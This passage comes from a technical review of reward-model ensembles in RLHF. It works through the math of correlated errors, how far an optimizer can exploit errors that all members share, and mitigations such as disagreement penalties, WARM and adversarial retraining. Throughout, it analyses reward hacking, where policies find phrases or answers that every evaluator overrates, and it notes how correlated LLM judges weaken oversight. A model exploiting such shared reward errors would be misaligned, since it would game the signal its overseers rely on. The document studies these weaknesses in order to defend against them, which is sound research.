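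This average already penalizes disagreement, because one firm "No" lowers it a lot. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the averaged logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. The policy therefore had to find phrases that worked on nearly all the evaluators, and Rentschler and Roberts report that most evaluators endorsed the wrong solutions. With a single evaluator, including the correct answer in its prompt for just 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

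## How much can an optimizer gain from errors that all members share?

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an optimizer can gain about three quarters as much from exploiting an ensemble of five as from exploiting a single model. Adding members never brings that figure below 71%, because averaging removes only the errors that members don't share. Both figures follow from upper bounds in Afrin and Shihab's August 2026 preprint. In recent studies, most measured correlations between language models' errors are between 0.25 and 0.55.

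### What averaging removes

Take one prompt, and let $q(a)$ be the true quality of answer $a$. If all members score on the same scale, the score from member $j$ is

$$r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a).$$

The offset $b_j$ is the same for every answer to the prompt and doesn't affect which answer wins, so we leave it out of the rest of the calculation. The error $e_j(a)$ varies from answer to answer and averages zero over the language model's answers. It is the sum of a shared error $c(a)$ and an individual error $u_j(a)$.

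Assume that the shared and individual errors are independent of one another and that every member's error has the same variance $\sigma^2$. The correlation $\rho$ between two members' errors is then the shared fraction of that variance, so $c$ has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and each $u_j$ has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging $J$ members divides the individual variance by $J$ and leaves the shared variance as it was. The error $\bar e$ of the ensemble mean therefore has variance

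$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J}=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right).$$

With independent errors, the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would give the same variance as the actual ensemble:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

As the ensemble size $J$ grows, the equivalent number of independent members approaches an upper limit of $1/\rho$. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, this limit is 2. Five members are then equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98.

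Disagreement depends only on the individual errors. Measured as the variance $s^2$, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

The error variance of the mean and the expected disagreement add up to $\sigma^2$. The table shows both quantities for an ensemble of five when $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective members | Limit as members are added |
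|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

If members are equally accurate, their mean is more accurate when they disagree more on average, because their errors cancel. In the table, the ensemble with the least disagreement has the least accurate mean.

A designer can't infer the error of the ensemble's mean from disagreement alone. For example, an average disagreement of 0.4 could come from five members whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, or from five whose errors are independent and have a variance of 0.5. The mean's error variance is 0.6 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

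### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores can solve this problem without outside information or further assumptions. For any ensemble and any set of true qualities, there is an alternative world in which the true quality of each answer $a$ is higher by some amount $h(a)$ and every member's error on that answer is lower by the same amount. The amount $h(a)$ may be negative and averages zero over the answers. Each score is quality plus error, so the scores are the same in both worlds, although the shared errors differ.

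For example, suppose every member scores long answers one point higher than short ones. Long answers may really be one point better, or length may add nothing and every member may overrate long answers by one point. Collecting more scores from these members, or adding members that behave the same way, doesn't help determine which is true.

The two worlds differ only in true quality, so to tell them apart a designer needs evidence about quality from outside the ensemble, such as human judgement or a program that checks the answer. Otherwise the designer has to assume something about the shared error, such as that it never depends on length, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption.

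### How much a search can gain

The variance of the mean describes the error on a typical answer, but an optimizer picks an unusual one. Suppose it samples $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest ensemble mean. Afrin and Shihab bound the overstatement, which is the amount by which the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality. Leaving out offsets, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}]\;\le\;\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

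where $v$ describes how widely the mean's errors spread. The main assumption is that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. If the errors are exactly normal, $v$ is the error variance of the mean.

The proof starts from the fact that the chosen answer's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates. Write $z_k$ for the mean's error on candidate $k$. For any positive $t$, $e^{t\max_k z_k}$ is no larger than the sum of the $K$ terms $e^{tz_k}$, and by assumption each of these averages at most $e^{t^2v/2}$. Taking logarithms gives

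$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big]\;\le\;\frac{\log K}{t}+\frac{tv}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals the bound. The argument doesn't require the candidates' errors to be independent.

The next table gives the bound for models whose individual scores have an error variance of 1.

| Reward | $v$ | Bound at $K=32$ | Bound at $K=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.0 | 2.63 | 4.29 |
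| Five members, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.04 | 3.32 |
| Unlimited members, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 3.03 |
| Five members, independent errors | 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.92 |

Going from 32 candidates to 10,000 raises the bound by 63% in every row, but the number of candidates needed to reach a given bound varies much more between rows. The bound reaches 2.63 at 32 candidates for one model, about 320 for five members with a correlation of 0.5, and about 1,000 for unlimited members at the same correlation. For five independent members, it takes about 34 million. An ensemble with correlated errors therefore allows some extra search, but far less than one with independent errors would.

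On average, the chosen answer's true quality is below that of the best of the $K$ candidates by at most twice the bound. The chosen answer has the highest score, so it can be worse than the best candidate by at most the difference between their errors.

Actual overstatements can be much smaller than these bounds. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, with 50,000 prompts each. They drew true qualities and each member's errors from normal distributions with a variance of 1. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss in quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. Good answers also get high scores, so the candidate with the largest error often doesn't get the highest score.

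In the earlier calculation with normal errors, one model's choice had 0.71 times the quality of perfect selection, and five independent members' choice had 0.91 times. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five members reach only 0.79 times. True quality still rises as $K$ grows, so a bound on overstatement isn't enough to predict when the true reward will start to fall.

### Where the assumptions fail

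The bound can fail if large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. For example, if errors follow a Laplace distribution with a variance of 1, which has heavier tails, the largest of 10,000 errors averages about 6.4, well above the bound of 4.29 for one model. Estimating the variance accurately doesn't rule this out, because two distributions can have the same variance and very different tails.

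Training can also violate the assumption that errors average zero. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the error on each new candidate still averages zero given everything the search has seen. A policy that has learned to write answers that the ensemble scores too high doesn't meet this condition, and they exclude such training from their guarantee.

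A standard inequality from information theory also limits the average error of a trained policy. If errors on the starting policy's answers satisfy the tail assumption, a policy at KL divergence $D$ from it has an average error of at most $\sqrt{2vD}$. At a divergence of 10, this limit is 4.47 for one model and 3.46 for five members with a correlation of 0.5. But the tail assumption must then hold for answers that the starting policy writes about once in 22,000 samples. At a divergence of 100, the relevant answers are too rare to check by sampling.

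### When a disagreement penalty reduces shared error

The calculations so far concern the plain mean. A disagreement penalty subtracts $\lambda s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the members' scores. In a large ensemble the individual errors nearly cancel in the mean, so the remaining error is $c-\lambda s$, with variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(c-\lambda s)=\operatorname{Var}(c)-2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(c,s)+\lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(s).$$

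The variance of $c-\lambda s$ is smaller than that of the shared error $c$ only if $\operatorname{Cov}(c,s)>\lambda\operatorname{Var}(s)/2$, so the disagreement $s$ must tend to be higher on answers that the members jointly overrate. If disagreement and the shared error are unrelated, the penalty only adds noise to the score.

In an invented example, two answers are equally good, but all members overrate one of them by 1 point. They score the other correctly on average. The penalty weight is 1.

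| Relation between shared error and disagreement | $s$ for the sound answer | $s$ for the overrated answer | Lead of the overrated answer after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise together | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unrelated | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Move in opposite directions | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

In the first row, a weight of 2.5 would remove the lead. In the second, no weight changes it. In the third, the penalty helps the overrated answer, and more so at higher weights. This could happen when all members score a formulaic answer highly but disagree about an unusual, good one.

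Even the best choice of $\lambda$ removes only a fraction $r^2$ of the shared variance, where $r$ is the correlation between the shared error $c$ and the disagreement $s$. A correlation of 0.3 removes 9% of the variance and lowers the search bound by about 5%, while 0.6 removes 36% and lowers it by 20%. Since $c$ is positive when the members overrate and negative when they underrate, $r$ is near zero for a penalty that rises equally with both.

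The tables assume that errors are normal and equally large on all answers, which is a bad case for the penalty. Under that assumption, disagreement is statistically independent of the error in the ensemble's mean, so it can't help identify which answers the ensemble overrates. Penalties can help when errors are larger on some answers than on others, or when a single member is very wrong.

Unfamiliar inputs may well increase shared and individual errors together, since both can come from a lack of data. Even then, the penalty can be too small to offset the shared error if disagreement rises too slowly. In the earlier example of reward models that overrate long summaries, disagreement rose with every extra character, but the penalty weight had to exceed 16 to cancel the false gain.

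### An audit of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective number of members in an ensemble of four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small language models, with 360 million and 500 million parameters, wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt. The study treated the scores of a separate reward model, built on Llama, as the truth. The four members were equivalent to 1.56 independent members on the first language model's answers and 1.49 on the second's. If the members were equally accurate, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.55, and adding more members of the same kind would never raise the effective number above about 1.9.

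The four-member ensemble reduced overstatement more than it improved the choice of answers. With 32 candidates, it overstated the quality of the chosen answer by 33% less than one DeBERTa model did for the first generator and 46% less for the second. The quality gap between the chosen answer and the best candidate shrank by only 10% and 16%, respectively. These comparisons lack paired statistics, and they don't separate the effect of having more members from that of having different ones.

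Using a reward model as the truth can also make the members' errors look more correlated than they are, because subtracting the reward model's score adds the same false error to every member. Suppose five members have an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the reward model's independent error also has a variance of 1. The measured variance is then 2 and the measured covariance is 1.5, so the correlation appears to be 0.75 and the effective number of members appears to be 1.25 instead of 1.67.

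Two stand-ins with independent errors can correct this. A designer measures the members' errors against each stand-in separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The stand-ins' own errors cancel in the covariance. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one noisy stand-in and 0.623 with two.

Finding two independent stand-ins is harder. Afrin and Shihab compared reward models built on Llama and Mistral, and the models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must measure quality poorly on the open-ended prompts, so the estimate of 1.5 effective members is uncertain too.

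A second audit avoided this problem by using mathematics questions with known answers. It covered every combination of five reward models, three of them built on DeBERTa. The 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of the 120 test questions, and for 44 of the questions at least one answer was correct. The table shows how often each aggregation rule picked a correct answer when all five reward models were used.

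| Rule | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the disagreement | 13 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Weights based on the measured error covariance | 13 |
| CARE, a method that models shared influences on the scores | 11 |

None of the differences from the plain mean is statistically significant. The penalized mean made one more correct choice than the plain mean, although the researchers had tuned its weight on separate data from the same task. Every rule left most of the 44 solvable problems unsolved.

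Averaging the five models still picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the individual models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). It also overestimated the quality of the chosen answer by less. Of the other rules, only the covariance weights did no worse than the plain mean on this second measure.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a certificate, a guaranteed limit on the loss for a given ensemble and task. They estimated the error variance from 80 pairs of answers and added a margin for sampling error. The median estimate was 0.017, but the margin was about 0.61, so in all 855 cases the guaranteed limit was no lower than the largest possible loss. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

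The audit is also limited in other ways. In the second test, only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, the task was school mathematics, and the search stopped at 32 candidates. At most, the results show that a penalty gave no clear advantage under light search, and they leave open how it would perform when a policy trains against the ensemble for thousands of steps.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

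Larger studies have measured shared mistakes between general language models, which increasingly serve as judges of other models' answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. On the first leaderboard, the pairs matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if wrong choices were random. On the second, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

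Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On the first leaderboard, this agreement was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the second leaderboard, having the same architecture added 8 points, coming from the same company added 7, and the same increase in accuracy added about 5.

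Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to what a reward model does. They subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings and found that the differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. At that correlation, an ensemble of any size would have at most about 1.5 effective members. However, the researchers labelled the résumés by hand and describe such ratings as subjective. Any quirk in the human ratings would appear as an error shared by all the models, as noise in a stand-in does.

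Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}},$$

where the expected agreement depends on the two models' accuracies and the number of options. For example, two independent models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, $\kappa$ is about 0.46. The full measure also takes into account the probability that each model gives to every option.

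Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so question difficulty explains little of the trend.

In one study, nine language models judged free-text answers without seeing the correct ones, and they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. After controlling for the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers, the correlation between its marks and its similarity to the judge ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. If the same happens with reward models, a policy built on a model similar to the ensemble's members could start out giving answers that every member overrates.

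Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number of members to a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

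Complete agreement in this panel was much weaker evidence than it would be with independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent. Human labellers disagreed on some of the items, so a few of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

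Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two answers, as a reward model does. The correlation was 0.44 and the effective number was 1.99. Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated on the sentence task than judges from different families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

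*SynthAVE* (2026) used the same formula for 21 judge configurations that checked labels for e-commerce data. The mean correlation was 0.36 overall, 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. The panel was still more accurate than every individual judge, so an ensemble can be useful even when its effective number is low.

### What pairwise correlations leave out

Groups of models with the same pairwise error correlations can differ in how often all their members fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a general proof. For example, suppose three models are each wrong half the time and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. If all three models' errors are independent, they are all wrong on one question in eight. If the number of wrong models is always odd, and the four ways this can happen are equally likely, they are all wrong on one question in four.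 If the number is always even, again with four equally likely ways, they are never all wrong.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, and a more detailed one that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1%. An error in the answer key would also make all the models appear to fail. The underestimate grew with the number of models and was absent for pairs, so it may matter less for an ensemble of five.

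On each of 79 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right option. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. Some model may pick the right option by guessing, which free answers don't allow. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often models fail together on the free text that reward models score. However, a panel of five language models graded the free answers, so errors that those judges share could have affected the count.

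The table compares the correlations. For Chen's tasks, the effective numbers come from applying the formula to the published correlations.

| Source | Task | Models | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Limit as models are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relation between two sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | Better of two answers | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| *SynthAVE* | E-commerce labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
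| Chen | Competition mathematics | 67 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Chen | Contest programming | 18 | 0.27 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Chen | Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

When models fail together, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of questions, though, at least one model was right. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

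### Ordinary answers and answers found by search

These studies measured errors on ordinary questions and didn't search for answers that the models overrate, so the correlation may be different on the answers that an optimizer finds. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings diverge during policy-gradient training. However, they measured the correlation between scores, which also reflects true quality, so their finding doesn't by itself show that optimization makes errors less correlated.

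The correlation between members' scores can fall while the correlation between their errors rises. Suppose that among ordinary answers, true quality has a variance of 1 and the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 0.25. Two members' scores then have a correlation of $1.25/1.5\approx0.83$, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose that after training, the answers are more alike in quality, with a variance of 0.2, while the variance of the shared error has grown to 1 and that of the individual errors to 0.5. The correlation between scores falls to $1.2/1.7\approx0.71$, but the correlation between errors rises to 0.67.

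The same distinction applies to *RoPoLL* (2026), which measured correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the scores of 13 language-model judges and inferred a limit of 1.4 to 2.0 effective judges. A correlation between scores can't show how many independent errors a panel makes, because two perfect judges would have perfectly correlated scores and no errors.

Selecting answers by the ensemble mean also increases the proportion of error that is shared. In the normal model with five members and a correlation of 0.5, shared error makes up half of each member's error variance but 83% of the chosen answer's overstatement, because averaging removes most of the individual error. With 32 candidates and a variance of 1 in true quality, the chosen answer's average errors are as follows.

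| Reward used for the choice | Shared error | Individual error | Total overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| Mean of five members | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

The ensemble reduces the optimizer's total gain from errors by a third, but the gain from shared errors grows slightly. The score contains less noise from individual members, so the optimizer's choice depends more on both true quality and shared error. This fits the five behaviors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in policies trained on an ensemble's mean.

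A shared error can also be too rare to affect a correlation on ordinary answers and still be easy for an optimizer to find. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes every member give it a very high score. A test on 1,000 random answers would miss the phrase about 90% of the time, and the measured correlation would then not reflect the error. A search over 12,500 answers, the largest number Coste and colleagues used, would find the phrase about 71% of the time.

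## Can ensembles be made to catch more errors, and at what cost?

Better-designed ensembles can catch more of the errors that differ between members, and some need little more computation than a single reward model. No way of combining the members' scores can expose errors that all members share. To catch those, a designer needs either evidence from outside the ensemble or an added assumption that the error violates. The disagreement penalty also rejects some good answers, and nobody can set its weight reliably without some access to the true reward.

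### Training members to differ

Reward models fine-tuned from one base model tend to be too alike, and few developers can afford to pretrain several. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, try to get varied members from a single base by rewarding variety during training. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains only a small correction to it. Member $j$ uses the weights

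$$W + B_jA_j,$$

where $A_j$ has only a few rows and $B_j$ only a few columns. For an ensemble built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the corrections amounted to 1.25% of the parameters.

Different random starts did not make these corrections varied enough, so Zhai and colleagues stack all the matrices $A_j$ into one matrix $A$ and add a term to the training objective that increases

$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F}.$$

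The numerator is the sum of the singular values of $A$, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. If each of five members has a single row of length 1, the ratio is 1 when all the rows are identical and $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ when they are perpendicular.

This term makes the members' weights differ but doesn't guarantee that their predictions will. A network can represent the length of an answer in many directions, so five members with perpendicular corrections can all learn to reward length. The training loss also fits only the mean of the members' scores. If the mean score should be 1 point higher for one answer than for another, two members with gaps of 3 and −1 fit as well as two that both have a gap of 1. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from fitting only the mean, and not from a lack of data.

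Zhai and colleagues tested the penalty in simulation. They relabelled a set of Reddit summaries with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained policies from four random seeds. Policies trained on the ensemble's mean reward clearly overoptimized, even though the ensemble's members had been trained to differ. Subtracting the members' standard deviation from the mean eliminated the overoptimization. This agrees with Coste and colleagues' results, but has the same limits as any test against a gold model.

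The diversity term's contribution is less certain. Disagreement in the ordinary LoRA ensemble rose quickly early in training and then hardly distinguished good answers from overoptimized ones, while in the diverse ensemble it rose gradually throughout. But the main comparison is between the whole method and a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so it doesn't show how much the added diversity improved the final policy.

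Zhai and colleagues also report a lower calibration error, but we can't conclude this from their formula. It groups pairs by the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, so almost every group contains only correct or only incorrect predictions. A perfectly calibrated model that always gives the answer it scores higher a 70% chance, and is right 70% of the time, would get an error of 0.3 instead of zero. The reported values lie between 0.48 and 0.52. The accuracy results are easier to interpret. On human preferences between assistant replies, accuracy rose from 68.5% with one model to 71.0% with an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0% with the diverse one.

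### Giving members different data or different bases

Training ensemble members on separate data reveals, as disagreement, the sampling error they would share if they all learned from the same comparisons. Suppose this error has a variance of $V$ for a model trained on all the comparisons and $5V$ for a model trained on a fifth of them. Five members trained on separate fifths have independent sampling errors, so their mean has a variance of $5V/5=V$, the same as one model trained on everything. But the expected disagreement from sampling error is $4V$, compared with zero for members trained on identical data.

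Training each member on separate data doesn't help when all the data share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers in every group of labellers. A designer could instead give the groups different instructions or recruit groups with different expertise, and the members would then disagree wherever the groups' biases differ. This requires either collecting more labels or accepting less accurate members.

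Members from different model families can expose biases that come from a base model. The judge panel in *SynthAVE* gives a rough idea of the benefit, although its judges were general language models, not reward models. Their mean correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between families, so most of the correlation remains even across families. For five equally accurate members, this reduction raises the effective number from 1.6 to 2.1 and lowers the bound on an optimizer's gain by about 13%.

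### Several heads on one backbone

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reduce the cost by training one network with three output heads. The network turns an answer into a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, and each head computes its own weighted sum of them. The reward is the minimum,

$$\hat r(x,y)=\min_i\; w_i^\top\phi(x,y).$$

They compared the version with heads against three separate reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, using a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters and three random seeds. The two ensembles had similar gold scores, while an ordinary single reward model led to overoptimization. The version with heads needed much less memory than the separate models, and one pass through the training data instead of three.

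Sharing a backbone gives the ensemble members more errors in common. If the backbone gives a bad answer the same features as a good one, each head will give both answers the same score, whatever its weights. Three separately trained networks might have made that mistake on different answers. The similar gold scores suggest that the shared errors did little damage, at least as measured by the gold model.

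Ahmed and colleagues write that they chose three heads partly because earlier work had found no gain from four or five members, but Coste and colleagues had found four noticeably better than three. Extra heads add almost no computation, though Ahmed and colleagues suspect that they would add noise instead of useful variety.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble can also become a single model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune $M$ reward models from the same pretrained network and average their weights:

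$$\phi_{\text{WARM}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i .$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the full set of weights of model $i$. Averaging works because fine-tuning from a common start keeps the models close enough that a weighted average of two models' weights gives a network at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless network. To vary the models, Ramé and colleagues change the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate, and start from different checkpoints of an earlier fine-tuning run.

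When the models' weights are nearly equal, the averaged network scores answers almost as the mean of the separate models would. The two scores differ when the models compute the same output in different ways. Ramé and colleagues argue that each training run memorizes wrong labels in its own way, and that averaging weights weakens this memorization while averaging scores preserves it.

A made-up example with a two-layer network shows how this can happen. Each feature contributes the product of two weights, one per layer. Five models have memorized the same wrong label, which adds 1 point to a bad answer. Each model memorized it through a different feature, for which both of its weights are 1 and the other models' weights are 0. The bad answer activates all five features.

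The mean of the five scores still includes the full false point, and a disagreement penalty would not remove it because all five models add it. In the network made by averaging the models' weights, both weights for each feature are 0.2, so each feature contributes $0.2\times0.2=0.04$ and the five together contribute 0.2. Averaging the weights therefore removes four fifths of an error that all the models shared. But if all five models reward length through the same feature, both weights stay at 1 and averaging does not reduce the preference for length.

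A policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by the study's stand-in for human preference. This doesn't show how WARM compares with an ordinary ensemble of the same size. In a longer training run, the control reward, which stood in for the true reward, still rose and then collapsed, but averaging up to ten models kept it higher and delayed the collapse.

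WARM produces a single network, so there is no disagreement to use as a penalty. A designer could keep the separate models to measure disagreement, but would then have to run all of them, as in an ordinary ensemble. WARM also requires models that share a pretrained base, which rules out the separately pretrained members that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

### Uncertainty without disagreement

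An uncertainty estimate doesn't have to come from an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods for reward models:

- twenty small networks on top of one frozen language model
- eight LoRA members
- one language model that scores each answer repeatedly with different parts switched off at random, known as dropout
- one linear head with a formula for the uncertainty of its weights

Each method gives every answer a score and an interval around it. When two answers are compared, the prediction counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. A confident mistake is a confident prediction that ranks the worse answer higher. For an ensemble, this means the members largely agree on the wrong answer.

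The linear head did best in most settings, but the twenty small networks did better when both were trained on one of the three preference datasets. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with a frozen language model improved a lot when that model had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. However, every head then has the mistakes the model learned from those pairs, so some of the gain in accuracy may come with more shared error.

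Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Confident correct predictions increased faster than confident mistakes decreased. The study tested the methods on fixed pairs of answers, not in policy training, so it can't show which estimate would be hardest for an optimizer to exploit.

The linear head is the clearest example of an estimate that doesn't need members to disagree. If $z$ is the list of features of an answer, its uncertainty is

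$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum_{i}(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top+\ell I,$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers in comparison $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\ell$ is a small constant. This is close to the uncertainty that Zhu and colleagues derived for their pessimistic method.

Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons in which the two answers typically differ by one unit of length, with $\ell=0.01$ and no correlation between features. The uncertainty is about 0.01 per unit for length and 10 per unit for a feature that never varied in the comparisons. The method therefore flags an answer with that feature, even if every model in an ensemble would give the answer the same score. But if the head wrongly adds 0.1 points per unit of length, an answer ten units longer gets a false gain of 1 and an uncertainty of only 0.1, so the penalty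 weight would have to exceed 10 to cancel the gain. Length varied in many comparisons, so its uncertainty is low even if the labellers were biased.

*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* also computes uncertainty from the reward model's last layer. It then uses distributionally robust optimization, which trains the policy against an unfavourable reward from a set of plausible ones. Choosing one unfavourable reward for the whole policy can be less severe than penalizing every answer separately. Suppose half of a policy's answers lie one unit above the reference on an uncertain feature and half lie one unit below. Separate penalties would lower the reward of every answer. But the policy's average on that feature equals the reference's, so no single weight on the feature can lower the policy's average reward relative to the reference.

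This approach can guard against an error that all ensemble members make, if the set contains a reward without it. As with Zhu and colleagues' method, the features must be able to express the difference.

### Penalizing distance from the starting policy

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalize answers whose features are unusual for the starting policy. They first train a reward model to compress each answer into features that help predict human preferences while discarding other information. If the starting policy's answers have mean features $\mu$ and covariance $C$, the squared distance of an answer with features $h$ is

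$$D^2=(h-\mu)^\top C^{-1}(h-\mu).$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to how much the features usually vary. For two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, an answer one unit from the mean has a squared distance of 1 if it deviates on the first feature and 100 if it deviates on the second. If the starting policy's features are normally distributed, 1% of its answers would have a squared distance above about 9.2. A test with that threshold flags the second deviation but not the first.

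Because the distance doesn't depend on disagreement, it can flag an answer that every member of an ensemble overrates. A distance penalty can also be more permissive than a KL penalty, which penalizes an answer for improbable wording even when its features are ordinary and its distance is therefore small.

But like a KL penalty, the distance penalty doesn't distinguish a real improvement from an equally unusual exploit. Lu and colleagues found that distance predicted the errors of dynamics models less well than disagreement did. The compression can also hide an exploit. If labellers rarely notice false claims, whether an answer is true does little to predict their choices, and the model may discard the information that would make a false answer look unusual.

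Miao and colleagues report that answers that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers across four language models and fifteen datasets. But they used GPT-4 to identify those answers, so the test gives little evidence about exploits that GPT-4 would miss, which may be the ones that reward models miss too.

### Retraining on answers that cause disagreement

A penalty steers a policy away from a reward model's errors without correcting them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement to find the errors and then retrain the reward model. They train a separate policy to write answers that the target reward model scores highly but on which an ensemble disagrees. One weakness they found was a high score for answers without any punctuation. They then add the policy's answers to the reward model's training data as the rejected answers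 in new comparisons.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that this made training more stable and more effective than conventional reward modelling, with both simulated and real preference data. Gleave and Irving, by contrast, found that using disagreement to choose pairs for labelling was no better than choosing at random. A likely reason for the difference is that they chose from a fixed pool of ordinary summaries, whereas a trained adversary can generate answers that no such pool contains.

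The search finds answers such as B in the opening example, which one member scored at 5.0 and the others below 1. It misses C, which all five members overrated equally, because C causes no more disagreement than a good answer. Retraining on disagreement therefore removes errors made by individual members but not the errors they share, which the optimizer can still exploit.

Adding the answers as rejected examples also assumes that an answer is bad if it scores highly and the ensemble disagrees about it. When the search finds a good but unusual answer, retraining teaches the model to reject it. Asking people to judge each answer would avoid this and could reveal unexpected errors, but it would take more labour.

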